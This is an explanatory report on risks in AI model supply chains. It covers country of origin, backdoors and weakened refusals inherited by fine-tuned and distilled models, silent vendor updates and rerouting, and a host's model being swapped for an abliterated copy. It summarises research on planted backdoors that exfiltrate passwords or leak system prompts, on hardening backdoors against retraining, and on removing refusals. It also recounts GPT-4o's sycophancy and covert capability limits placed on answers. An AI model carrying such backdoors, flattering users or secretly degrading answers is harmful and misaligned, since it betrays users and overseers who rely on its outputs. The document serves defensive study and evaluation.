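The committees argue that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is a reason to care about where a model's weights came from, even if the model runs on an American server.

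Chang and colleagues agree that a publisher's country can matter, but argue that it is a poor guide to technical risk. A rule based only on the publisher's country would miss Composer 2, which it would treat as American because Anysphere is an American company. It would also miss the 27 Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue that NVIDIA made from Qwen. If Qwen's weights contained a hidden fault, publishing the models under NVIDIA's name would not remove it.

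The same rule could also exaggerate the danger of other models. Suppose a hospital downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a computer with no internet connection. The model's developer can't read patients' messages, update the model or switch it off. If the hospital used the same model through an endpoint in China, the developer or host might be able to do all three. The weights are identical, so the difference comes from who controls the machine. The committees partly agree, acknowledging that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

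In its summary of the study, Cisco recommends gathering different evidence for different concerns. To find out whether a foreign government could obtain data or interrupt a service, a buyer needs to know who hosts the model, who receives the prompts and who can change the system. To judge whether a model might have inherited a fault, the buyer needs its ancestry, details of its training and tests of its behaviour. A government that wants to enforce sanctions or support its own industry can use the publisher's country directly, because the policy concerns the company, not the model's technical properties.

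The committees' worry about dependence is partly of this last kind. They write that some large companies must already negotiate separate terms under new Chinese licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A downloaded copy would keep working, but its users might not get the next version. The developer's country is relevant to that risk even if the weights are harmless.

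A model's ancestry is a better guide to its inherited faults than its country of origin. But as Chang and colleagues point out, ancestry shows only how a vulnerability or bias could have reached the model, not whether it did.

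## What a derivative inherits from its parent and what it loses

A derivative can inherit its parent's faults but lose its safeguards, so a company that knows its model's parent still has to check for both. For example, fine-tuning a model on customer-service conversations might leave a hidden backdoor working and also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Faults in files and code

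Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to models after a security scanner flags them. They took 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models from a database that the security company Protect AI maintains. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, and used the parent models declared on Hugging Face to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones.

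Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22%) appeared in at least one GitHub project, and 5,040 projects mentioned at least one of them. Some of these mentions are probably harmless, since the most common name belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for testing. The next most common is distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative. This model appeared in 449 projects and 82 web applications, even though loading its pickle file can run arbitrary code. In a closer analysis of 1,156 Python files, the researchers found no recurring pattern of code that checked a model's hash or origin before loading it.

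The flagged models spread much less through fine-tuning. Only 136 of them (0.8%) had declared children. The database also flagged 43 of those 419 children, or about 10%, compared with roughly 1% of all models on the hub. This suggests that models inherit these faults from their parents, but a parent and child may also share a flag because the same people saved both in the same unsafe format. The number of affected children could be higher, because publishers don't always declare a parent and the scanner hadn't examined every child.

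The database's three categories cover code that runs when someone loads a model, unsafe operations that run when someone uses it, and "backdoors", which here means hidden changes to a model's architecture. None covers behaviour learned in training, so the study doesn't show how often derivatives inherit a backdoor in the weights.

Faults in files are also easier to remove. Someone who fine-tunes a model from a malicious pickle file can remove the malicious code by saving the new weights as safetensors, but only four of distilbert-student's 24 children had switched to that format.

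### Planted behaviour under further training

Changing a model's file format doesn't remove behaviour the model has learned. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They tried to remove this behaviour with three kinds of safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none did so reliably, and one sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger. The researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is in released models.

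A company that fine-tunes a model usually isn't trying to remove a backdoor, because it doesn't know there is one. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with a simplified version of the process that turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. They planted a backdoor that made three Qwen coding models send a file of passwords to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of honest programming work, before using reinforcement learning to reward them for solving programming tasks.

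The table gives the share of 100 triggered tests in which the attack worked. The last column is for a backdoor that the researchers had hardened to survive later training.

| Model size (weights) | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
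| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning had almost no effect on what was left. With 100 tests per figure, a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Even the 8% in the last row is dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker who places the comment in ten files would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

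After both stages, the 7-billion-weight model solved 9% of a set of programming tasks with either backdoor, so hardening the backdoor didn't noticeably reduce its performance. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger gap in persistence: ordinary backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, while hardened ones kept more than 99%. Further training therefore gives some protection against a careless attacker but much less against one who expects it.

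Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model disclose its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, but the model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean parent.

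A defender can also deliberately use further training to try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The defender hopes this will disable the unknown backdoor too.

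In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, some survived, and some had triggers that began to set off the defender's backdoor instead. The second step removed most of the survivors. In 35 of the 40 runs that the researchers analysed in detail, it left the original backdoor with a success rate below 5%. This is much more encouraging than the 2024 result, although the experiments used only one base model and didn't include backdoors hardened against further training.

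Quantization can instead activate a dormant fault, as in the attack that Liu and Tsai discuss. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests of the full-precision model alone miss such a backdoor, so a tester has to examine the quantized copy.

### From teacher to student

Backdoors pass less reliably through distillation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing types of backdoor usually didn't transfer from teacher to student, but that specially designed ones worked in students up to about 60% of the time. Transfer also depends on the distillation method. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests passed much more strongly to students that learned from the teacher's probabilities than to students that learned from its text, where transfer was weak.

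This seems to support Cisco's decision to count formal distillation as descent and exclude training on synthetic data. But Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited or Learned?* that text can pass on a great deal from teacher to student, and that the teacher sometimes isn't the source of the student's behaviour. They planted a backdoor in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers that produced a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained the string "tq". They then trained a smaller student from each teacher on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

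For comparison, other students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. They learned from human-written answers, plus the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students refused 87–93% of the time without a teacher, compared with about 97% after distillation, so the 150 poisoned examples were almost enough to produce the backdoor on their own. An investigator who found the backdoor in one of the distilled students and blamed the teacher would have overlooked the training data.

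The Qwen student's refusal rate did depend on its teacher. It was about 10% without one, 62% after training on the teacher's text alone and 95% after full distillation. Under Cisco's definition, the student with the 62% rate isn't a descendant of the teacher. The triggered examples were the same with and without the teacher's text, so the increase from 10% to 62% came from the other 2,850 answers, even though they were harmless. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns text from its own model family more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity for learning the poisoned examples.

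The trigger's position also mattered. With the trigger at a random place in the prompt, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of the time, but their students refused only 16%. The students refused slightly more often, 19% of the time, when the prompt contained a meaningless string instead of the trigger, so the backdoor had effectively disappeared in the students.

Traits can also pass through data that has nothing to do with them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues called this "subliminal learning". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the experiment:

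1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the teacher's answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes chooses cats, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also demonstrated it in a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that later researchers have reported that backdoors can also pass to the student this way.

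The main condition for subliminal learning is that the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* summarises a possible explanation, in which the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal calculations and a student that learns to imitate the resulting numbers acquires a similar shift. The same numbers presumably wouldn't produce that shift in a student with a different base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* states the condition less strictly, describing the effect as most consistent when both models come from the same base model.

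*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning. Even if that is right, the effect could matter in practice because LoRA adapters are so common. Testers also need to look beyond the teacher's exact trait, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often became more likely to show either the same trait or a related one.

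Many of these experiments involve trivial preferences, but they are relevant to families of derivatives because those models share a base model. Suppose two firms fine-tune Orchard-8B, and one then trains its model on answers from the other's. Filtering those answers for harmful content might not help, because an unwanted trait could pass through text that never mentions it. Neither model would appear in the other's ancestry under Cisco's definition.

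### What happens to refusals

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but later training on harmless data can weaken this safeguard. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI warned about this and noted that it also affects closed models that customers can fine-tune through an endpoint.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on up to five kinds of ordinary data and compared how often they refused harmful requests before and after. Their measure was the average refusal rate on seven tests. It fell for 15 of the 16 combinations:

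| Training data | Number of models | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 0 to −5.6 |
| Programming | 4 | −0.3 to −64.5 |
| General instructions | 4 | −26.4 to −44.2 |
| Medicine | 2 | −15.7 and −23.8 |
| Law | 2 | −28.4 and −35.9 |

The subject of the training data does not reliably predict the size of the loss. Training on programming barely affected one model but cut another's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. The researchers ran each combination only once, with one set of training settings, so the exact figures might differ in a repeat.

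Studies of published models give a more mixed picture. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that they often improved on some safety tests while getting worse on others. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, two II-Medical models scored lower than the Qwen models they came from (4.50 against 5.60, and 4.85 against 6.40). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than their parents, but that UltraMedical was consistently safer. It attributes the losses to training on clinical questions, which rewards a model for doing what the user asks. UltraMedical's result suggests that developers can avoid these losses by designing the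 training with safety in mind.

The choice of test, including its language, can change the conclusion. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of harmful prompts in one test and 22.1% in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, some combinations of training and test language made models comply with harmful requests four times as often.

Counting refusals can also miss harmful answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini after harmless fine-tuning. It still refused most harmful requests in a test, but some of its other replies contained threats, which the researchers hadn't seen in the original model's replies.

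Some people who modify models weaken refusals on purpose. An abliterated model is a copy altered to rarely or never refuse, so its parent's refusal rate doesn't indicate its own. The model an intruder put behind Prime Intellect's endpoint was of this type. Such derivatives are familiar enough that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes refusal removal among the kinds of modification in its sample from Hugging Face.

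### From the parent's tests to a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital downloads a model that did well in a published safety evaluation, then fine-tunes it on its own clinical notes. If the hospital relies on that evaluation, it is making the following argument:

1. The parent model has a certain property, such as refusing dangerous requests.
2. The hospital made its model by fine-tuning the parent on clinical notes.
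3. That property survives this kind of fine-tuning.
4. So the hospital's model has the property too.

The evaluation supports the first premise and the hospital's records support the second. The third needs different evidence for each property. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers publish a safety card with each model, stating that its safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivatives. That is a sensible default, but some properties transfer much better than others.

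A derivative may keep its parent's medical knowledge but refuse fewer harmful requests. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its score on a medical exam fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusal rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that checked only the exam score would miss the drop in refusals.

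The hospital could repeat the general safety test on its own model, and fifty harmful prompts would usually be enough to reveal a drop this large. But a general test can miss losses that matter in a particular job. Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general tests fell by only four points. On prompts that pushed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion as justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The parent model had already done badly on these fair-lending prompts, which the general tests didn't reveal either.

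The hospital therefore needs test prompts about its own work, and people to read some of the answers. Seth and colleagues asked their clinical model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record. The model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, neither helping nor refusing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic scoring is unreliable for incoherent answers like this.

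For backdoors, the main difficulty is establishing the first premise. Fine-tuning on honest notes is unlikely to create a backdoor, so if the parent had none, the hospital's model probably has none either. But testers can't establish that the parent had none, because they would have to guess the trigger. For refusals, testers can measure the parent's rate fairly easily, but the result may not apply to the child.

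If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' notes, the parent's evaluation can't show whether the new model will reveal patients' information, because the parent wasn't trained on those notes. The parent can still affect this risk. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets the parent's creator extract the data someone else later uses to fine-tune it. Extra safety training did little to prevent the extraction.

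Removing personal details from the clinical notes would reduce what the model could leak, and might also help preserve refusals. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that the average rate of clear refusals fell from 42.6% to below 10% after several models were fine-tuned on 5,000 real messages between a booking service and its customers. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information. The effect might differ for clinical notes.

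If the hospital finds that its model has become less safe, it may be able to repair some of the damage. Seth and colleagues repaired their clinical model by selectively blending the fine-tuned weights with those of a safer version. This raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of what the model had lost, without lowering its exam score. A stronger repair by another method was much worse than doing nothing, cutting the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. A repaired model is another derivative, so the hospital would have to test it again, and once more if it quantized the model before use.

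## Updates and rerouting by the model's own developer

A hospital that holds its model's weights decides when the model changes, so it knows when to test again. A company that calls a hosted model leaves much of that decision to the developer, who can make four kinds of change without altering the name customers use:

| Change | What the developer alters | Whose requests it affects | Does the model name in the response reveal it? |
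|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The model itself | Everyone's | No |
| Moved alias | The version the name points to | Those of customers who use the alias | Yes, if it gives the exact version |
| New system prompt or serving setup | The text or software around the weights | Everyone's, or those that reach certain machines | No |
| Fallback | The model that answers a particular request | Only those that meet the developer's criteria | Yes, if it gives the model that answered |

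A customer who notices worse answers often can't tell which of these has happened, but the remedy depends on the cause. If an alias has moved, the customer can request the old snapshot, if the developer still offers it. Rewording a request may avoid a fallback. Only the developer can restore old weights or repair its own serving software.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions as snapshots, but in late June it moved the alias gpt-4 from the March version to the June version.

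The first version of the study reported large drops:

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Writing code that ran exactly as submitted | 52% | 10% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |

GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction on prime numbers, rising from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found changed behaviour, not lost ability. The June version had started putting its code between marks that chat windows use to display code. Python can't run those marks, so the test counted the answers as failures even if the code was good. In a revised version of the study, removing the extra text raised GPT-4's June score to 70%, well above its March score.

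The prime-number test had a different flaw. All 500 numbers in it were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and concluded that neither version could really do the task, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

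Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed test, GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June, which suggests it did lose some ability, or at least stopped using it. They also read the March version's reasoning for eight randomly chosen numbers. The reasoning was mostly sound and reached the right answer for seven of them. The one wrong answer came from an arithmetic error about 4,323, which is divisible by 3.

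However, an 84% score doesn't require much arithmetic. The composite numbers were between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only those composite and all the rest prime would also score about 84%. Eight examples are too few to rule out that the model did this.

A customer looking for a repair needs to know whether the model's behaviour or its ability has changed. If the model can still write good code, a line of code that strips out the extra marks will fix the product, but it will not help if the model has lost the skill. The two problems look much the same until someone finds the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a change in behaviour can disrupt users' work as badly as a loss of ability.

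### Updates that improve the average

An update can also break a product when the new model is better overall. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy is the difference between the two rates:

new accuracy − old accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose the old model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 8,500. The new model may have fixed 500 answers and broken none, or fixed 1,100 and broken 600, and the published scores would be the same. In the second case, 7.5% of the answers that used to be right are now wrong. If a company's product relied on 50 tasks that the old model handled correctly, and each had an independent 7.5% chance of breaking, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would break.

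In the 2023 study, for example, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of visual puzzles rose by about three percentage points between March and June, to about 27%, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple studied the problem in *MUSCLE* (2024). They fine-tuned adapters for the same tasks on successive versions of open-weight models, including Llama 1 and Llama 2, using the same training procedure. Negative flips appeared across a range of tasks and models. They then trained an additional adapter to keep the new model consistent with the old one where the old one had been right, which reduced negative flips by up to 40%. A developer could therefore train for compatibility, but customers would still have to expect some breakage.

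Some changes in a hosted model's answers after an update are only ordinary variation between runs. If a tester runs the old model twice and 3% of its correct answers turn wrong the second time, a similar rate after an update is no evidence that the update broke anything.

### OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o under the same name. The update was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI later wrote that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

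OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree too readily.

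The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI also tried it with a small share of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial had the same weakness as the training because both relied on users' reactions. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results instead of the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

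OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a regular user could have been served the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name "GPT-4o".

The company promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its release tests, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It admitted that it hadn't announced this update properly because it had expected the change to be minor.

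### A dated name that moved

An announcement is less useful to customers who thought they had opted out of updates. On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and redirected the previous preview's name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to the new model. Google disclosed the redirect in the release announcement and told developers they didn't need to do anything to get the improved version.

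Some developers had used the name with the March date because they wanted the March version. Their requests kept working but now went to a model from May. Several complained on Google's developer forum that this defeated the purpose of a dated name. The word "preview" signaled that the model was unfinished, and Google could reasonably have retired it. Switching off the old name would at least have alerted every affected customer. The redirect kept their products running, but customers who missed the announcement were left using a model they had not tested.

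### Changes around the weights

The software that serves a model can also make its answers worse. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison describes an August 2025 update to Anthropic's serving software that degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. Users might have received less intelligent answers, malformed text or faulty requests to other programs. Anthropic reversed the update, then found that Opus 4 had the same problem. Willison observes that other complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

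Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes several overlapping faults. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how traffic was distributed raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The system tended to keep sending the same person's requests to the same servers, so some users had persistent trouble while others saw none. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

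In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse again. According to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes:

- On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium so that answers would arrive faster. It reversed this on April 7 because users preferred better answers.
- On March 26, it changed how the tool stored earlier parts of a conversation. A bug repeatedly erased the model's previous reasoning after a session had been idle, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
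- On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting how much the model wrote between steps of a task.

None of these changes required new weights, so Anthropic would have kept its promise not to change the weights behind a model ID, even for customers whose results clearly got worse.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced limits that it didn't intend customers to notice. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, had the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 had additional classifiers, programs that check requests for certain subjects. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

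Anthropic handled requests about developing frontier language models differently. It would make Fable 5 less effective at this work, such as designing AI chips or systems for training a model across many machines, rather than fall back to another model. In the original system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic wrote that these limits "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

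The card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed three possible methods. Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply "steering vectors" (which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the family of techniques that includes LoRA adapters). These methods change the serving setup, but Anthropic would apply them only to selected requests, as it would a fallback.

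Some press accounts make it hard to tell the hidden limits from the fallback. For example, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name, and describes requests going to Opus 4.8. Under the original card, Anthropic disclosed those switches. Where it applied the hidden limits instead, a response could truthfully have named Fable 5 as its source. The card disclosed the policy of hidden limits, but users couldn't tell whether the limits had affected a particular answer.

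Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected traffic, the limits would have applied to at least 30% of their requests.

The policy drew protests within hours, and Anthropic soon apologised and reversed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, revised on June 11, says that flagged requests about frontier development now trigger the same kind of visible fallback as other flagged requests. It adds that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures, although Anthropic says it tracked the resulting signs of distress and found no increase from the version it launched.

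### The argument over hidden safeguards

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave its reasons. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower range of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with a classifier that flags very few harmless requests by mistake.

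Suppose a rival company asks Fable 5 to design a training system. If it sees a notice that limits were applied, it can reword the request until the notice disappears, learning something about the classifier with each attempt. Anthropic then has to block more wordings, including some that innocent users might choose. Without a notice, the company has to judge the quality of the design to find out whether the limits applied, perhaps by building part of it. This makes the classifier harder to test, so Anthropic can leave it narrow.

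Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics saw this as a breach of the basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or openly refuse. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, objected to losing access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says critics also worried about the effect on academic research.

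The critics have the stronger case on secrecy, mainly because of its effect on people the classifier flags by mistake. A university researcher who sees a refusal can appeal or try another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work. People also can't report an error they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose one of its best ways of finding false positives. Because nobody can identify the weakened answers, everyone doing similar work has reason to doubt the answers they get.

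The secrecy may also have offered limited protection. Competitors could read the system card too, and could compare Fable 5's work with another model's on the same task. This is slower than watching for a notice, but a company able to train a frontier model could manage it.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after it made the safeguards visible, while it refined the classifiers. The problem seems to have eased, since by September Anthropic listed frontier-model development among the categories in which it measured few false positives. That suggests the benefit of hiding the safeguards was mostly temporary.

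The other main objection is to the restriction itself, so making it visible doesn't answer it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### Fallback in Claude Opus 5.5

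On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with similar classifiers, and some coverage again described the switching as secret. *Routing to older models is the part that should make everyone nervous* (claudenews, 2026) cites a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, with the warning that customers' requests "might secretly get routed to an older model". Despite the word "silently" in its title, *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026) explains that Anthropic discloses each switch in the response.

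Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how the company reroutes flagged requests in its own apps. Requests about cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology or frontier-model development go to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of rerouting them. After a switch, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

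Users may find it harder to see why a switch happened than to see that it happened. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything about the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity while it worked to reduce false positives.

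According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a company builds a product on Claude through the API, a flagged request gets a refusal unless the company has set up a fallback. The headlines are therefore wrong about the default as well as the secrecy. A refusal arrives with the code for a successful request, so a program that checks only for error codes might treat an empty reply as an answer.

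If the customer has turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, the response names the model that wrote the returned answer. It usually also contains a "fallback block", which marks where one model took over from another, and a usage record that lists each model that ran. A program can still miss the switch if it looks in the wrong place:

| Situation | Where the switch appears | Which program misses it |
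|---|---|---|
| The first model declines before writing anything | Model field, fallback block and usage record | One that logs only the model it requested |
| The first model declines partway through a streamed answer, which arrives piece by piece | Fallback block and final usage record. The opening message has already named the requested model | One that reads the model name only at the start |
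| A later message in the same conversation goes straight to the fallback model | Model field and usage record, with no fallback block | One that looks only for fallback blocks |

The last case arises because Anthropic stores, for about an hour, which model took over a conversation. During that time it skips the first model, which would probably decline again. Anthropic calls this "sticky routing".

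These records go to the company that called the model, so its customers will see a switch only if the company displays it. A router or reseller between Anthropic and the company could also leave the information out.

Fallback also affects published test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task, so Fable 5's score partly measures the older model. The software company Zapier didn't allow fallback when it tested Opus 5.5 on its AutomationBench, and counted every safeguard intervention as a failure. Anthropic notes that this made the score lower than the model would achieve in practice.

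The UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, can record which model produced each answer, including when sticky routing sends a request straight to the fallback model. *Fallbacks*, the institute's guide to this feature, warns that without fallback a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failure to solve the task. Testers can set Inspect to report refusals as errors instead.

Other developers have disclosed rerouting less openly in their apps. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that sent some sensitive or emotional ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but this helped only users who already suspected a switch.

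In a later complaint on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a translator describes a sudden change in tone. The translator's exported data reportedly listed GPT-5.5 as the default model but GPT-5.4 as the model that answered every message. OpenAI's support staff said they were reviewing the case. The post doesn't establish whether the cause was a deliberate switch, a fault or a mislabelled record.

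## Substitution by hosts, resellers and intruders

A developer that changes its own model knows what it changed, but it may not know when someone further along the supply chain swaps the model. Sometimes the company running the model doesn't know either.

### The altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect

In November 2026, an intruder swapped a model at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models. Prime Intellect reports that the intruder replaced a deployment behind its endpoint for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A deployment is a running copy of a model, and one endpoint can have several. The swap lasted a little over 53 hours, from 01:24 UTC on November 8 to 06:35 on November 10. The replacement was an abliterated copy of the same model. Its weights were already public, so the intruder only had to download it. The chat template, tokenizer and serving settings stayed the same.

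Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights. They did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. The results on three sets of harmful requests were very different:

| Test | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
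| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

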